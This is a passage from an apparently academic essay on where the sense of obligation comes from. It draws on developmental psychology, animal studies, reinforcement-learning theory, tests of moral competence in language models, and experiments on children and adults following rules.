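Tomasello agrees with much of this. He says that people belong to many groups with conflicting demands, and that each person has to decide which demands to accept and so builds her own moral identity. This concedes a lot, because once the girl judges her friends' norms for herself, their approval no longer explains what she feels bound to do. Tomasello can say that she answers to an ideal group, and he does write of "everyone who would be one of us" in his reply to Darwall. But if the ideal group contains only people who share her standards, they will agree with her about the classmate, and their agreement cannot explain why she thinks tormenting him is wrong.

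The developmental psychologists Jeremy Carpendale and Charlie Lewis doubt the first step. In *Tomasello's tin man of moral obligation needs a heart* (2020), they argue that seeing a partner as an equal would not make a child feel obliged to that partner. They think that concern for others comes first. Babies form intense attachments by six months, and they learn to communicate within those relationships, among adults who treat them as persons and expect them to respond. A child gradually notices how others feel when she ignores them. On this view, respect and obligation grow out of mutual affection, first towards people close to the child and later towards others.

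Tomasello thinks that affection gives children their basic social motives, while obligation is "another voice" that judges those motives. Many mammals care for their young as devotedly as humans do but, as far as anyone knows, have no idea of obligation. This shows that affection isn't enough to produce obligation, but not that a child could acquire obligation without affection. Carpendale and Lewis could accept that human babies need conversation as well as affection. In a study by Marshall and colleagues, children of five and over thought that parents have to do things for their own children that other people don't have to do. Tomasello predicts that two- and three-year-olds would not think so.

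Rotella and colleagues treat the feeling of obligation as an estimate of social payoffs. Tomasello replies that bad social consequences produce obligation only when a person accepts the standard by which others would judge her, so that she cares what "we" think of her and not just what "they" think. Otherwise, he says, it is hard to see why she would apologise, or feel guilty on her own. Rotella and colleagues could answer that apologies limit the damage to a reputation. But Tomasello's condition gives the right result for the student whose friends sneer at him for staying sober. He dreads the sneering but does not think he deserves it, so he feels pressure without obligation.

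In Tomasello's account, to feel obliged a child has to understand that her partner is entitled to complain, and she must apply the standards of a role to herself. She needn't be able to state a rule. Rewards and punishments can teach her that dropping the bench has bad consequences for her, but Tomasello does not explain obligation by those consequences. He thinks that even returning favours produces only gratitude unless the two people see themselves as a "we". His evidence is that young children who fail to return a favour typically do not apologise or make excuses.

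### Parents, friends and grooming

Carpendale and Lewis begin with the care of human babies, while Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026), in *Social interdependencies*, trace morality to parental care in animals generally. A bird that leaves its nest to find food has to bring some back, so its motive to care for its chicks has to persist when it can't see or hear them. Parents and young also disagree about how much care is due. A young monkey, for example, may throw a tantrum when its mother stops nursing it. Van Schaik and colleagues find in such relationships both a felt obligation to help, which they call minimal morality, and expectations about what the other party should do, which they call minimal normativity. They propose that the hormonal mechanisms behind parental care later came to support bonds between adults. Such bonds need both the obligation and the expectations, because a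 partner might accept help and give none.

They cite studies of several primate species as evidence of felt obligation. In these studies, an animal that has just been groomed is more likely than usual to come to the groomer's aid. In wild chimpanzees, grooming raises levels of the hormone oxytocin only if the two animals have a bond. Touch may be especially important. In one review of experiments and observations, about 73 per cent of the studies that involved grooming found that animals returned help, compared with 38 per cent of those in which animals exchanged tokens. With so few studies, however, this difference could easily be due to chance.

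None of this shows that the groomed animal feels obliged. Van Schaik and colleagues pair a "hot" vocabulary, which includes obligation and conscience, with a "cold" one that refers only to motivation and evaluation. The observations support the cold description. A monkey might help its groomer because it likes the groomer, or because helping has led to more grooming in the past. If Tomasello is right that children can return favours out of gratitude alone, the same could be true of monkeys.

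The word "expectation" is similarly ambiguous. In an experiment by Brosnan and de Waal (2003), capuchin monkeys that received cucumber while a neighbour received a grape became less willing to take part, and some threw the cucumber at the experimenter. They may have objected to the unequal rewards. Alternatively, they may have objected to how the experimenter had treated them, whatever the neighbour got, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the social disappointment hypothesis. Van Schaik and colleagues favour this second explanation and treat the reaction as a protest against a partner who has let the monkeys down. But the monkeys may have predicted a grape, wanted one and been frustrated, with no idea that the experimenter owed them anything.

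Van Schaik and colleagues' account requires little understanding from the animal, which must only recognise its partner, remember how the partner has behaved and react to a shortfall. Inherited hormonal responses and a history of rewarding exchanges could plausibly produce all of this. Van Schaik and colleagues agree with Tomasello that norms shared by a whole group are rare outside our species, but their explanation is that intervening in other animals' quarrels is dangerous, while a peaceful group benefits everyone, including those who took no risk. Human foragers shared food across the whole camp, so each had a stake in how all the others behaved.

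### The sense that something fits

The American philosopher Hannah Ginsborg has described a simpler kind of normativity that does not require a partner. In *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011), she considers a child who has learned to count by twos and, on reaching 40, says "42". The child may feel that 42 is the right thing to say, although she cannot state the rule "add two" and has no concept of addition. Ginsborg calls this sense of appropriateness primitive because it does not depend on the thought that 42 agrees with a rule. The child takes 42 to be appropriate given how she has been counting, and she has no further justification. This account could avoid the regresses that Boghossian and Sellars described, because "42" can seem correct to her before she grasps any rule.

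Practice and correction clearly explain why the child says "42", but less clearly why that answer seems appropriate to her. A rat that has learned a maze turns left without hesitation, and we need not suppose that turning left seems correct to it. Ginsborg treats the sense of appropriateness as something beyond a trained tendency and does not try to reduce it to anything else. It is hard to say how this sense differs from the ease of doing something familiar. If the child protests when somebody says "43", that is some evidence of a difference, but she may just dislike having a habit disturbed.

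Even if Ginsborg is right, appropriateness is only part of obligation. A child who says "43" instead of "42" has made a mistake, but she has not let anyone down and does not feel compelled to say "42" against her wishes. Ginsborg was writing about rules and meaning, not guilt. Her account could supply the idea of correctness that a mere aversion lacks, but it would not explain why some correct actions feel compulsory.

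Kristin Andrews gives a sense of appropriateness a similar place in her account of social norms, which she calls naïve normativity (2020). She proposes four conditions that develop early in humans:

1. The individual can tell agents from other things.
2. It is sensitive to the difference between members of its own group and outsiders.
3. It learns the group's traditions from others.
4. It is responsive to appropriateness.

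*In search of animal normativity*, by Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, lists evaluative emotions among the prerequisites in Andrews's model, so the responsiveness in that model may consist largely in feeling. The model does not require an individual to think about what others believe it ought to do, which an influential theory by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri seems to require. Andrews therefore thinks great apes may have social norms.

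Some animals adopt arbitrary local habits. Chimpanzees in one group began wearing a blade of grass in the ear, and monkeys that join a new group may give up their old food preferences for the local ones. Such cases partly meet the third condition. Whether they meet the fourth depends on what responsiveness to appropriateness means. If it means feeling comfortable when doing as others do and uncomfortable otherwise, reward learning could produce it, since Heyes's evidence suggests that agreeing with others is itself rewarding. But a newcomer may feel uneasy eating alone without thinking that it is doing anything wrong. If the monkey must also think that eating the old food is wrong *here*, it is not obvious that its history of rewards could produce that thought, and observers would need more evidence than a change of diet to detect it.

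### Keeping other people predictable

Andrews does not say why fitting in should feel urgent. Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett offered an answer in *The sense of should* (2021). They assume that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and that mistaken predictions use up energy, because the brain has to process and learn from what it failed to foresee. Other people are among the hardest things to predict, and they become even harder to predict when someone violates their expectations. So a person can keep her surroundings predictable by doing what others expect of her. Theriault and colleagues think the "sense of should" is the pressure to do this.

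If the dinner guest starts eating before the others have food, her hosts may laugh, stare or say nothing, and she will have to work out what their reaction means. If she waits, the evening goes as everyone expects. In this theory, she can feel obliged to wait without fearing a penalty or wanting to impress anyone. In *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, Westra and Andrews note that Theriault and colleagues distinguish this kind of social obligation from reputation-seeking, from copying people who seem to know better, and from moral obligation, in which a person acts on her own convictions. The theory is therefore not meant to cover the girl who defies her friends.

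A person moved in this way has to work out what others expect, but she does not have to represent a rule or think the expectation justified. The pressure also differs from ordinary reinforcement, because the dog's prediction error concerned how good or bad an outcome was, whereas Theriault and colleagues mean any burdensome surprise. Still, an engineer could get much the same behaviour from a reward learner by deducting points whenever the people around it acted unpredictably. If such an agent learned to wait at table, it would do so to avoid losing points, as the red-square agent did when it took the longer way round.

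The theory's main weakness is that people can expect something without being entitled to it. Everyone in an office may predict that a colleague will be late, and be surprised if he arrives on time. He still ought to be on time, and he may well feel that he ought to. The bully was also predictable, and the boy kept him that way by staying out of the street. If Theriault and colleagues mean what others demand rather than what they predict, then avoiding surprise no longer explains the pressure. The daughter with the ashes is also a problem for the theory, since there is nobody left for her to surprise.

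### A mechanism for storing norms

In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2006), the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich explained obligation by proposing that humans inherit a psychological system with two parts. An acquisition mechanism infers the local norm from other people's behaviour and stores it. An execution mechanism detects when a stored norm applies and produces motives to comply and to punish people who don't. This explanation doesn't rely on partners or expectations. A person may have a stored rule without being aware of it or able to state it.

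Both motives are intrinsic, meaning the person wants to comply and to punish as ends in themselves. A newcomer who watches people take off their shoes at a door, and sees someone scowl at a visitor who keeps his on, could store the norm within minutes and feel uncomfortable keeping hers on, even though no one has ever punished her for it. Reward and punishment matter here mainly as evidence of what the norm is, whereas in the learning theories they create the motive. Sripada and Stich therefore give reward history a much smaller role than Bain or even Heyes does.

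The motive to punish helps with the case of the man who dreads the bully's street, which several theories of obligation as fear couldn't handle. He has a strong aversion to the street, but he doesn't object when other people walk down it, so he hasn't stored "nobody may walk here" as a norm in Sripada and Stich's sense. Other theorists think a norm doesn't require a motive to punish. According to Westra and colleagues, Theriault's group treats punishment by bystanders as a separate way of enforcing conformity, and Jonathan Birch treats it as one of many kinds of behaviour that norms regulate.

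A stored rule with an intrinsic motive attached is close to a sense of obligation, but it may still fall short. A person could feel driven to straighten crooked pictures and to scold whoever left them crooked, while thinking her own behaviour ridiculous. She would have both motives without thinking that anyone ought to care. Sripada and Stich could answer that people do feel bound by norms they reject, as the woman who cannot leave food on her plate seems to. That is plausible for a norm she absorbed as a child, but it fits less well with Bain's vegetarian, who adopted her rule deliberately. Westra and Andrews report that Daniel Kelly, who has developed the theory, accordingly distinguishes two ways of taking on a norm. In internalisation, an automatic process stores the rule and makes it motivating. In avowal, a person adopts the rule through slow, effortful thought to govern herself.

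### Pluralism and the marching crickets

Westra and Andrews argue that no single psychological process underlies social norms, and that the mechanisms most likely differ from norm to norm and from person to person. In a bus queue, for example, three passengers may all wait their turn, one from habit, another to avoid criticism and a third because she thinks the people in front are entitled to board first.

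Westra and Andrews think researchers have confused two things to explain. One is what they call ought-thought, a psychological capacity to acquire, obey and enforce norms. The other is a normative regularity, which Westra and colleagues define as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioural conformity within a community". This definition does not mention rules, feelings or beliefs about what anyone ought to do.

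Mormon crickets eat those that do not march, so their marching meets the definition of a norm or comes close. A critic can call this a counterexample, because a definition that finds a norm in a cannibal swarm fails to capture what norms are. Westra and his colleagues accept the result because they want to find the patterns first and investigate the psychology afterwards.

The proposal has a precedent in research on animal culture. In the 1990s, sceptics insisted that culture requires teaching and imitation, and the debate stalled. Researchers then agreed on ways to identify traditions by behaviour alone, found them in animals as different as chimpanzees and fruit flies, and only later asked what kinds of learning sustained each one. The debate about norms in animals has similarly stalled over which mental capacities norms require. Westra and Andrews point out that proof that chimpanzees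 represent rules would not settle the question for theorists who think norms depend on feelings and do not require rules, or for Tomasello, who requires shared intentions as well.

Someone can accept pluralism about norms without accepting pluralism about obligation. They could agree that habit and fear keep most of the queue in order and still hold that only the third passenger feels obliged to wait, because only she thinks others are entitled to go first. But the argument weakens the assumption that a theory explaining one kind of case must explain them all. The best evidence for Tomasello's theory comes from children with partners, and the theory may be better at explaining why a person feels she owes her friend a lift to hospital than why she feels she cannot leave half a potato on her plate.

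## Which behaviour could tell the accounts apart

Three passengers may wait their turn in a bus queue for three different reasons, and an observer can't tell their reasons apart just by seeing them wait. Researchers on artificial agents have studied this problem mathematically because they want programs to infer what people want from what they do. They have found that a single pattern of behaviour reveals very little about motives, and that changing the conditions can reveal more.

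### Any behaviour can look like reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to produce behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and looks for a reward function (an assignment of a number to each situation or act) that would explain it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, pointed out that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well.

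The extreme case is a constant reward, as Amin and Singh (2016) explain in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a dog gets one point a minute whatever it does. It earns as much by leaving the meat alone as by eating it or chasing its tail, so every way of behaving is optimal. If someone says that the dog maximises some reward, without specifying which reward, nothing the dog does could contradict them.

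Amin and Singh distinguish this ambiguity from two others. One is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, since only the units differ. The other arises because behaviour in one setting may fit several reward functions that differ in more than their units, and an experimenter can reduce it by changing the setting. For example, if the agent that loses a point for every step takes four extra steps to avoid the red square, the penalty for crossing the square must be at least four points. If the agent walks straight across when the way round takes six extra steps, the penalty is at most six. Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter who can design the settings freely needs only a small number of them to recover the rewards, apart from their units, unless the rewards are constant. Under somewhat different assumptions, *Identifiability in inverse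 reinforcement learning* (2021) found that two settings are typically enough.

These results assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into behaviour, perhaps badly. Suppose a child leaves a toy alone. Her reward function might give her a point for doing exactly what she does, and she chooses well. It might instead take a point away for this, and she always chooses the worst option. Or she might behave this way whatever her rewards are. All three descriptions fit everything she does. Preferring the simplest description doesn't help, because these are about as simple as any. They conclude that an observer also needs assumptions about the agent's rewards or rationality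 that can't be derived from behaviour alone.

These results neither support nor refute the view that obligation is expected reward. If someone says that the daughter scatters her father's ashes because she finds it rewarding, and his only evidence is that she scatters them, he has merely described her act again. But Bentham specified the neighbours' ill will in advance, and Bain the punishments of childhood, so evidence could show that either was wrong.

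### Rules that a simple reward cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked whether a designer can find a reward for every task she might set. They considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the present situation and act, and proved that there are tasks that no such reward can express.

One of their examples has two situations and two possible acts. In a family version of it, a boy has tea at two friends' houses on alternate days, and at each house he can take the biggest slice of cake or leave it. His mother's rule is that he must take it at one house, whichever he likes, and leave it at the other. She gives him *a* points for taking it at the first house, *b* for leaving it there, *c* for taking it at the second house and *d* for leaving it there. The two ways of obeying earn *a + d* and *b + c*, and the two ways of disobeying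 earn *a + c* and *b + d*. Each pair adds up to *a + b + c + d*, so no choice of points can make both ways of obeying earn more than both ways of disobeying.

She could solve the problem by rewarding the boy for doing the opposite of what he did the day before. That reward depends on history, so it is not a Markov reward unless his memory of yesterday counts as part of his present situation. The proof therefore applies only to rewards that ignore the past. Abel and colleagues also found the limit outside contrived examples. When they generated tasks at random in small simulated environments, nearly all the conditions they tried produced some tasks that no Markov reward could express. However, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that they proved their theorem by counterexample and did not give general conditions for when a Markov reward can express a task.

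The two results are compatible. For any single pattern of behaviour, such as a boy always taking the big slice at the first house, there is a reward that fits it. But a rule may allow several patterns and forbid the rest, and there may be no Markov reward that separates the allowed patterns from the forbidden ones. Neither result shows why the boy behaves as he does. He could obey his mother's complicated rule purely from fear, as long as he remembered what he did yesterday. He could also feel bound by the rule "never take the biggest slice", which a simple reward expresses perfectly. Abel and colleagues left for future work the question of whether reward can produce the right kind of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

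Rewards also differ from requirements in that they come in degrees, whereas an act is either forbidden or not, as Knoks and Slavkovik point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. A deduction of five points is worse than one of three, but neither number marks an act as forbidden. They suggest that the nearest equivalent of "ought" in a reward learner is whatever its best overall policy includes. By that standard, the red-square agent ought to cross the square as soon as the way round becomes long enough, which is why the deduction looked like a fee.

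### Inferring norms and inferring rewards

*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) compares a program that infers rewards from behaviour with one that infers norms. The norm-inferring program looks for a short logical formula that the demonstrator's behaviour satisfies much better than random behaviour would. The formulas can refer to time, as in "from now on, do this until that happens".

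In their first experiment, a simulated robot cares for a patient who can signal that he wants care or no longer wants it. At each step, either signal has a one in ten chance of appearing. The robot must give care if and only if the patient's latest signal asked for it. A program with this rule explicitly built in gave 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each, and the reward-inferring program then tried to do the same. In every one of 500 trials, it chose the wrong action on 30 to 70 per cent of the steps. Its description of the situation included any signal the patient was giving at that moment but not the last one he had given, so between signals it could not determine whether he wanted care.

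The demonstrator in the second experiment followed no norm. The experimenters gave each square of a 16-square grid a random reward, and the demonstrator moved to collect as much reward as it could, although one move in five did not go as intended. The norm-inferring program found formulas that fitted the demonstrator's movements, then followed those formulas. In many of the 50 trials, it earned nearly as much as the demonstrator.

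Kasenberg and colleagues present this as an advantage of inferring norms, but they ran only two of the four pairings. They assumed that a program can infer rewards from a reward-driven demonstrator. They also did not show the norm-inferring program learning the care rule. They argued that it could in principle, but admitted that the search would take a long time.

A critic may object that the robot needed only one more piece of information, the patient's current wish. Kasenberg and colleagues reply that designers who knew what to add would practically know the norm already. Storing the robot's entire history would not help, because the robot would then never be in the same situation twice. They accept that another program might learn what to remember as it learns the reward. This reply is reasonable, but it means the first experiment is about memory, not obligation. Even the rule-governed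 demonstrator worked by minimising a measure of how long it was breaking the rule.

The second experiment bears more directly on the dispute, because the program found norms in behaviour that rewards alone had produced. Kasenberg and colleagues defend this as an instance of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, treating something as if it had beliefs and aims because this helps to predict it. That is a good defence when the aim is prediction, but the result is also a reason not to conclude that a dog grasps a norm just because the norm fits its behaviour. A rule may fit the behaviour closely without playing any part in the dog's mind.

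### What each account predicts

Changing the conditions reveals more than watching the same behaviour for longer, provided proponents of each account specify the reward in advance. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, describe a simulated shopper that can buy or steal a trinket. The trinket is worth 60 to the shopper and costs 30, and the penalty for getting caught stealing is 100. Ignoring a small penalty for time spent in the shop, buying yields 30, while stealing yields, on average, 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in two, stealing yields only 10, so the shopper buys the trinket, as an honest customer would. If the chance falls to one in ten, stealing yields 50, and the shopper learns to steal.

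Five other changes might separate the accounts of obligation in a similar way, and the table below shows what four accounts predict for each. The first two columns cover the two forms of reward learning. Felt appropriateness is the sense of fit that Ginsborg and Andrews describe in different ways. An asterisk marks a prediction that does not distinguish its account, because another account predicts much the same or because the prediction is too vague to test.

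| What changes | Cached value | Planning for reward | Felt appropriateness | Grasp of a binding norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The punisher leaves for good | Keeps complying* | Stops at once | Keeps complying* | Keeps complying* |
| The reward or punishment no longer matters to the learner | Keeps complying* | Stops at once | Keeps complying* | Keeps complying* |
| Someone else breaks the rule, without harming the learner | Ignores it, unless objecting has paid off before* | Ignores it, unless objecting will pay off* | May feel uneasy or object* | Disapproves, and may object at some cost |
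| Someone entitled to do so explains that the rule no longer applies | Changes slowly, with new experience* | Changes at once, but only if the sanction goes too | Changes slowly, if at all* | No longer thinks the act required, even if the sanction remains |
| The learner breaks the rule by accident, where accidents bring the same punishment as deliberate breaches | As uneasy as after a deliberate breach* | As worried as after a deliberate breach* | No clear prediction* | Feels less guilty than after a deliberate breach |

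Whether someone still complies after the punisher leaves can separate planning from the other accounts, because a planner who knows that no penalty will follow has no more reason to comply. But a learner with separate cached values for the punisher's presence and absence, as the low-ranking macaques may have had, would also stop at once. And a planner who expects to feel guilty would keep complying even when alone.

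Making the outcome worthless deals with the first complication, because the punisher can stay in the room. Suppose a girl loses a sticker whenever she interrupts her teacher, but she no longer wants stickers. If her restraint comes from planning, she will now interrupt. If it comes from a cached value, she will keep holding back for a while.

The motive of avoiding guilt is harder to remove. Suppose the daughter were offered a pill that would prevent her from ever feeling bad about burying the ashes in the garden. If she keeps her promise only to avoid guilt, the pill would remove her reason for keeping it. If she thinks she owes it to her father, she would probably say that the pill doesn't change what she has to do. Experimenters have no such pill, and people may be wrong about what they would do with one.

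Continued compliance in these cases counts against planning for outward rewards, but it doesn't show that the learner grasps a norm. Her reaction to other people's breaches is more informative about that. A cached value for her own act gives her no reason to mind when one stranger does the same thing to another. If she thinks a norm binds everyone, she will think it binds the stranger too. But she might object because adults have praised her for telling tales. She might also feel bound by a rule but apply it only to herself, as some vegetarians do, and so not object when others break it.

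Cancelling the rule is probably the best test in the table, as long as the experimenter changes the rule and the sanction separately. Suppose a father tells his daughter that her brother's old toy is now hers, but she knows her brother will still scream if she picks it up. If she is a planner who hates the screaming, she will leave the toy alone, as before. If she has grasped a norm about her brother's property, she may leave it alone too, but she will no longer think she has to. In another version, the toy is still her brother's, and a visitor with no say in the matter tells her she can take it because nobody will ever find out. The planner takes it, while a girl who grasps the norm may be tempted but still thinks the toy is not hers to take.

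A feeling that changes slowly is weaker evidence. The woman who cannot leave food on her plate may once have understood her parents' rule as binding and kept only a cached value, so her unease does not show that she never understood the rule.

Accidents help distinguish the accounts only if the punisher treats them as harshly as deliberate breaches. If parents excuse accidents, any child who can tell them from deliberate breaches will learn to fear punishment less after an accident. But suppose a boy's parents have always punished him equally for breaking a cup by accident and for throwing one. If he still protests that he didn't mean it, and believes that this ought to count, fear of punishment would not explain why. Even then, he might have picked up the distinction from other adults who do excuse accidents.

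None of the five changes clearly separates cached value from felt appropriateness. New cases don't clearly separate them either. Ginsborg's child feels that "42" is right even if nobody has ever rewarded her for saying it, but cached values also spread to cases that resemble old ones. Experimenters have nothing definite to look for until someone says what felt appropriateness adds to a trained tendency.

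### What words can add

The most promising test depends on cancelling a rule, which is difficult with animals because it usually means telling someone that the rule no longer applies. A trainer can teach a dog a word that permits it to take the meat, but the dog may have learned only that taking food after that word brings no scolding.

Animals also cannot say what they take a rule to be. A dog that leaves meat on a plate may have learned to avoid plates, to avoid that table, or to avoid eating while a particular person is watching. Researchers can tell these apart by moving the meat or sending the person away, but they still won't know whether the dog treats what it has learned as a rule.

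Language models present the opposite problem. They can state a rule, justify it and describe how guilty they would feel about breaking it, but they learned to do this from a large amount of human writing about obligation. We would therefore expect them to do it fluently whether or not they grasp the norm as binding. Knoks and Slavkovik note the complaint that a reward-trained agent can give no real justification for an act except that "it maximized the reward". A language model can give a much better justification, but that doesn't show that the justification influenced what it did.

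Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, call one form of this the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. They begin with Noam Chomsky's distinction between what a speaker knows of a language and how she uses it on a given occasion, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, describes the moral version in an article by UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. Moral performance means producing appropriate answers, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

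There is a similar difference in arithmetic. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and predicting people's answers would not in itself make it good at mathematics.

Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on problems that are unlikely to occur in their training text, such as one involving artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also recommend asking the same question in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to identical questions when the format changed from multiple choice to a brief open reply. Further tests would change one detail at a time. For example, a competent model should judge a lie to one's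 wife more acceptable if it protects the secret of her surprise party, but should not change its answer if the lie happens on a Monday instead of a Tuesday.

These are good tests of whether a model tracks the considerations that bear on a judgment, and they resemble the table's method of changing one condition and observing the result. People may disagree about the right answers because, as Haas and colleagues stress, norms vary between cultures. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes first checking whether a model's judgments meet certain structural conditions, without using a human standard. But a model could pass every such test and still not treat a norm as a reason for its own conduct, just as an expert on tax law may not intend to pay tax. May doubts that present systems have even moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

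Children also learn to talk about obligation from other people, but there are reasons to trust what they say more than what a language model says. A four-year-old has heard far fewer sentences than a language model has processed, so she is less likely to be repeating someone else's answer to an unusual question. Her words also come with behaviour that she did not learn from text. When she says that she mustn't touch a toy, an observer can also see whether she hesitates, whether she stops her brother from taking someone else's toy, and whether she relaxes when her father says the toy is hers.

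## Compliance after the reward or punishment is gone

A four-year-old who says she mustn't touch a toy may believe it or may only be repeating what adults have told her, so psychologists have watched what children do once the adult leaves. A child who grabs the toy as soon as the door closes was probably holding back because of the adult. Continued restraint is harder to interpret, because an aversion learned through punishment can last after the punishment stops.

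### Children and the forbidden toy

The best-known experiments of this kind compare mild threats with severe ones. In *Effect of the Severity of Threat on the Devaluation of Forbidden Behavior*, Aronson and Carlsmith (1963) tested 22 children aged about four at the Harvard Preschool. An experimenter whom the children knew well showed each child five toys and ranked them by asking which of each pair the child would rather play with. He then put the child's second favourite on a table, said he had to go out for a few minutes, and told the child not to play with it. In the mild version, he said he would be annoyed if the child did. In the severe version, he said he would be very angry, would take all his toys home and never come back, and would think the child was just a baby.

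He watched through a one-way mirror for ten minutes, then came back and went through the pairs again. Each child heard both threats, about 45 days apart, and half the children heard the severe one first. No child played with the forbidden toy under either threat, though one or two touched it. The threats differed in their effect on how much the children wanted the toy afterwards.

| What the experimenter did | Ranked the toy higher afterwards | Ranked it the same | Ranked it lower |
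|---|---|---|---|
| Forbade it with a mild threat | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Forbade it with a severe threat | 14 | 8 | 0 |
| Took it away with him | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The last row comes from a later session with half of the children, in which the experimenter carried the toy out of the room without forbidding anything. Children evidently tend to want a toy more after ten minutes without it, perhaps because they have grown tired of the other four. The severe threat did not change this tendency, but the mild threat worked against it.

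Aronson and Carlsmith attributed the result to cognitive dissonance, an unpleasant tension people feel when two of their beliefs conflict. A severe threat gives a child ample reason to give up a toy she wants, but a mild one gives her much less, and she can ease the tension by deciding that the toy isn't so good after all. The textbook chapter *Changing attitudes by changing behavior* presents a rival explanation, self-perception, which involves no tension. On this view, people infer what they think and feel from their own behaviour. The child notices that she has left the toy alone with little to fear, and concludes that she can't like it very much.

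In both explanations, the child draws a conclusion from her own obedience, which involves more than adjusting a stored value after a punishment. But her conclusion is about the toy, not about what she ought to do. Like Joyce's man who hates liver, a child who no longer wants the steam shovel reliably avoids it, so she has little occasion to feel that she must.

The experiment is also weak evidence that the effect lasts. When the children returned for their second session, 5 of the 11 who had first heard the mild threat ranked the forbidden toy lower than they originally had, compared with 2 of the 11 who had first heard the severe threat. Aronson and Carlsmith acknowledged that a difference this small could be due to chance.

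Jonathan Freedman tested behaviour directly in *Long-term behavioral effects of cognitive dissonance* (1965). He told children not to play with a very desirable toy, threatened them either mildly or severely, and left them alone with it. Several weeks later, he gave the children who had not played with it another chance to do so, this time without the threat. Most of the children who had heard the severe threat now played with the toy, and most who had heard the mild one did not. This result, more than Aronson and Carlsmith's, supports the common claim that mild threats produce more lasting avoidance.

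Freedman's result is hard to explain with the simplest theories of obligation as fear. If the children had obeyed only to avoid punishment, both groups should have played with the toy once the threat was gone. If the threats had instead left an aversion, the severe threat should have left the stronger one. But the children who stayed away may just have lost interest in the toy, as the younger children at Harvard did.

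An experiment Mark Lepper published in 1973 makes it less likely that loss of interest explains every effect of mild threats. He used the same kind of prohibition with seven- and eight-year-olds, and about three weeks later they played an unrelated game in which they could win prizes by reporting false scores. The children who had obeyed under a mild threat cheated less than those who had obeyed under a severe one. Finding a toy dull would not make a child honest about her score. Lepper thought the children had concluded, roughly, that they were the kind of children who do as they are told. This comes closer to a sense of obligation, because such a child has to recognise reporting a false score as another thing that good children don't do. She might still be honest only because she enjoys thinking of herself as good, as Hume's theory would predict.

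### Adults alone with an arbitrary rule

Experiments with adults can remove more of the usual reasons to comply. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports experiments with about 14,000 people, most of them American online workers. In the basic task, a participant moved a circle across a computer screen to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. She started with 20 units, worth one dollar in total, and lost one every second. The instructions explained that she would earn the most by going as fast as possible, and that the rule was to wait until the light turned green, which took 12 seconds. There was no penalty for jumping the light, no one else gained or lost by it, and the experimenters could not find out who she was.

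Waiting, as the rule required, cost people about half of what they could have earned. Of the 4,970 people who went straight to the task, 70 per cent waited. Another 2,762 people first had to answer questions about how waiting would affect their earnings, and 58 per cent of them waited. Some of those who waited without answering the questions may therefore have overlooked the cost, but most people who had just worked it out still waited.

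Participants may have been acting from a driver's habit of stopping at red lights. To test this, Gächter and colleagues replaced the traffic light with a grey area and a cross, and told participants to wait until the cross disappeared. About 60 per cent of 1,251 people did so. A habit of stopping at red lights doesn't explain this result, but a general habit of following instructions could.

People's behaviour when they repeated the task is harder to explain by learning from outcomes. In one group, 239 people who had answered the questions about earnings did the task three times on their own. Of these, 50 per cent waited the first time, 63 per cent the second and 59 per cent the third. So at least 13 per cent jumped the light, kept the extra money and then waited on the next attempt. Someone who learned only from the task's outcomes would have become less likely to wait. Boredom or curiosity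 may explain some of these changes, but neither is an obvious reason for so many people to give up money.

People who are alone can still care about what others would think or do. Gächter and colleagues asked another group how most people would regard jumping the light, and about 90 per cent answered that most people would find it at least somewhat inappropriate. They then asked further participants to decide whether they would wait in each of five cases, which ranged from almost nobody disapproving of jumping the light to almost everybody. The share who would wait rose with disapproval, from 35 to 56 per cent. The figures were similar when the cases differed instead in how many other people waited.

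Watching others break the rule also reduced compliance, but only to a limited extent. When one person in a group of at least two others jumped the light, the share of participants who waited fell by about eight percentage points. When participants saw six others jump it, 55 per cent still waited, compared with 77 per cent of those who did the task a second time without seeing anybody. Theriault and colleagues explain obligation as pressure to do what others expect. This could explain why some participants followed the majority, but it does not easily explain why others waited while everyone around them went.

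Some people would wait in all five cases. Combining their experiments, Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23 per cent of people followed the rule whatever others did or thought, and about 30 per cent followed it only if enough others followed it or disapproved of breaking it. They treat the 23 per cent as a lower bound on intrinsic respect for rules.

The last experiments restored the missing motives one at a time. With no consequences for anyone else and no punishment, 55 per cent waited. When jumping the light cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61 per cent waited. Adding a one in ten chance that anyone who jumped the light would lose all their earnings made almost no difference, but raising that chance to nine in ten increased compliance to 78 per cent. So a serious threat of punishment increases compliance, but most people waited even when they had nothing to fear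 from anyone. This is strong evidence against Bentham's view if it is meant to explain why people ordinarily follow rules.

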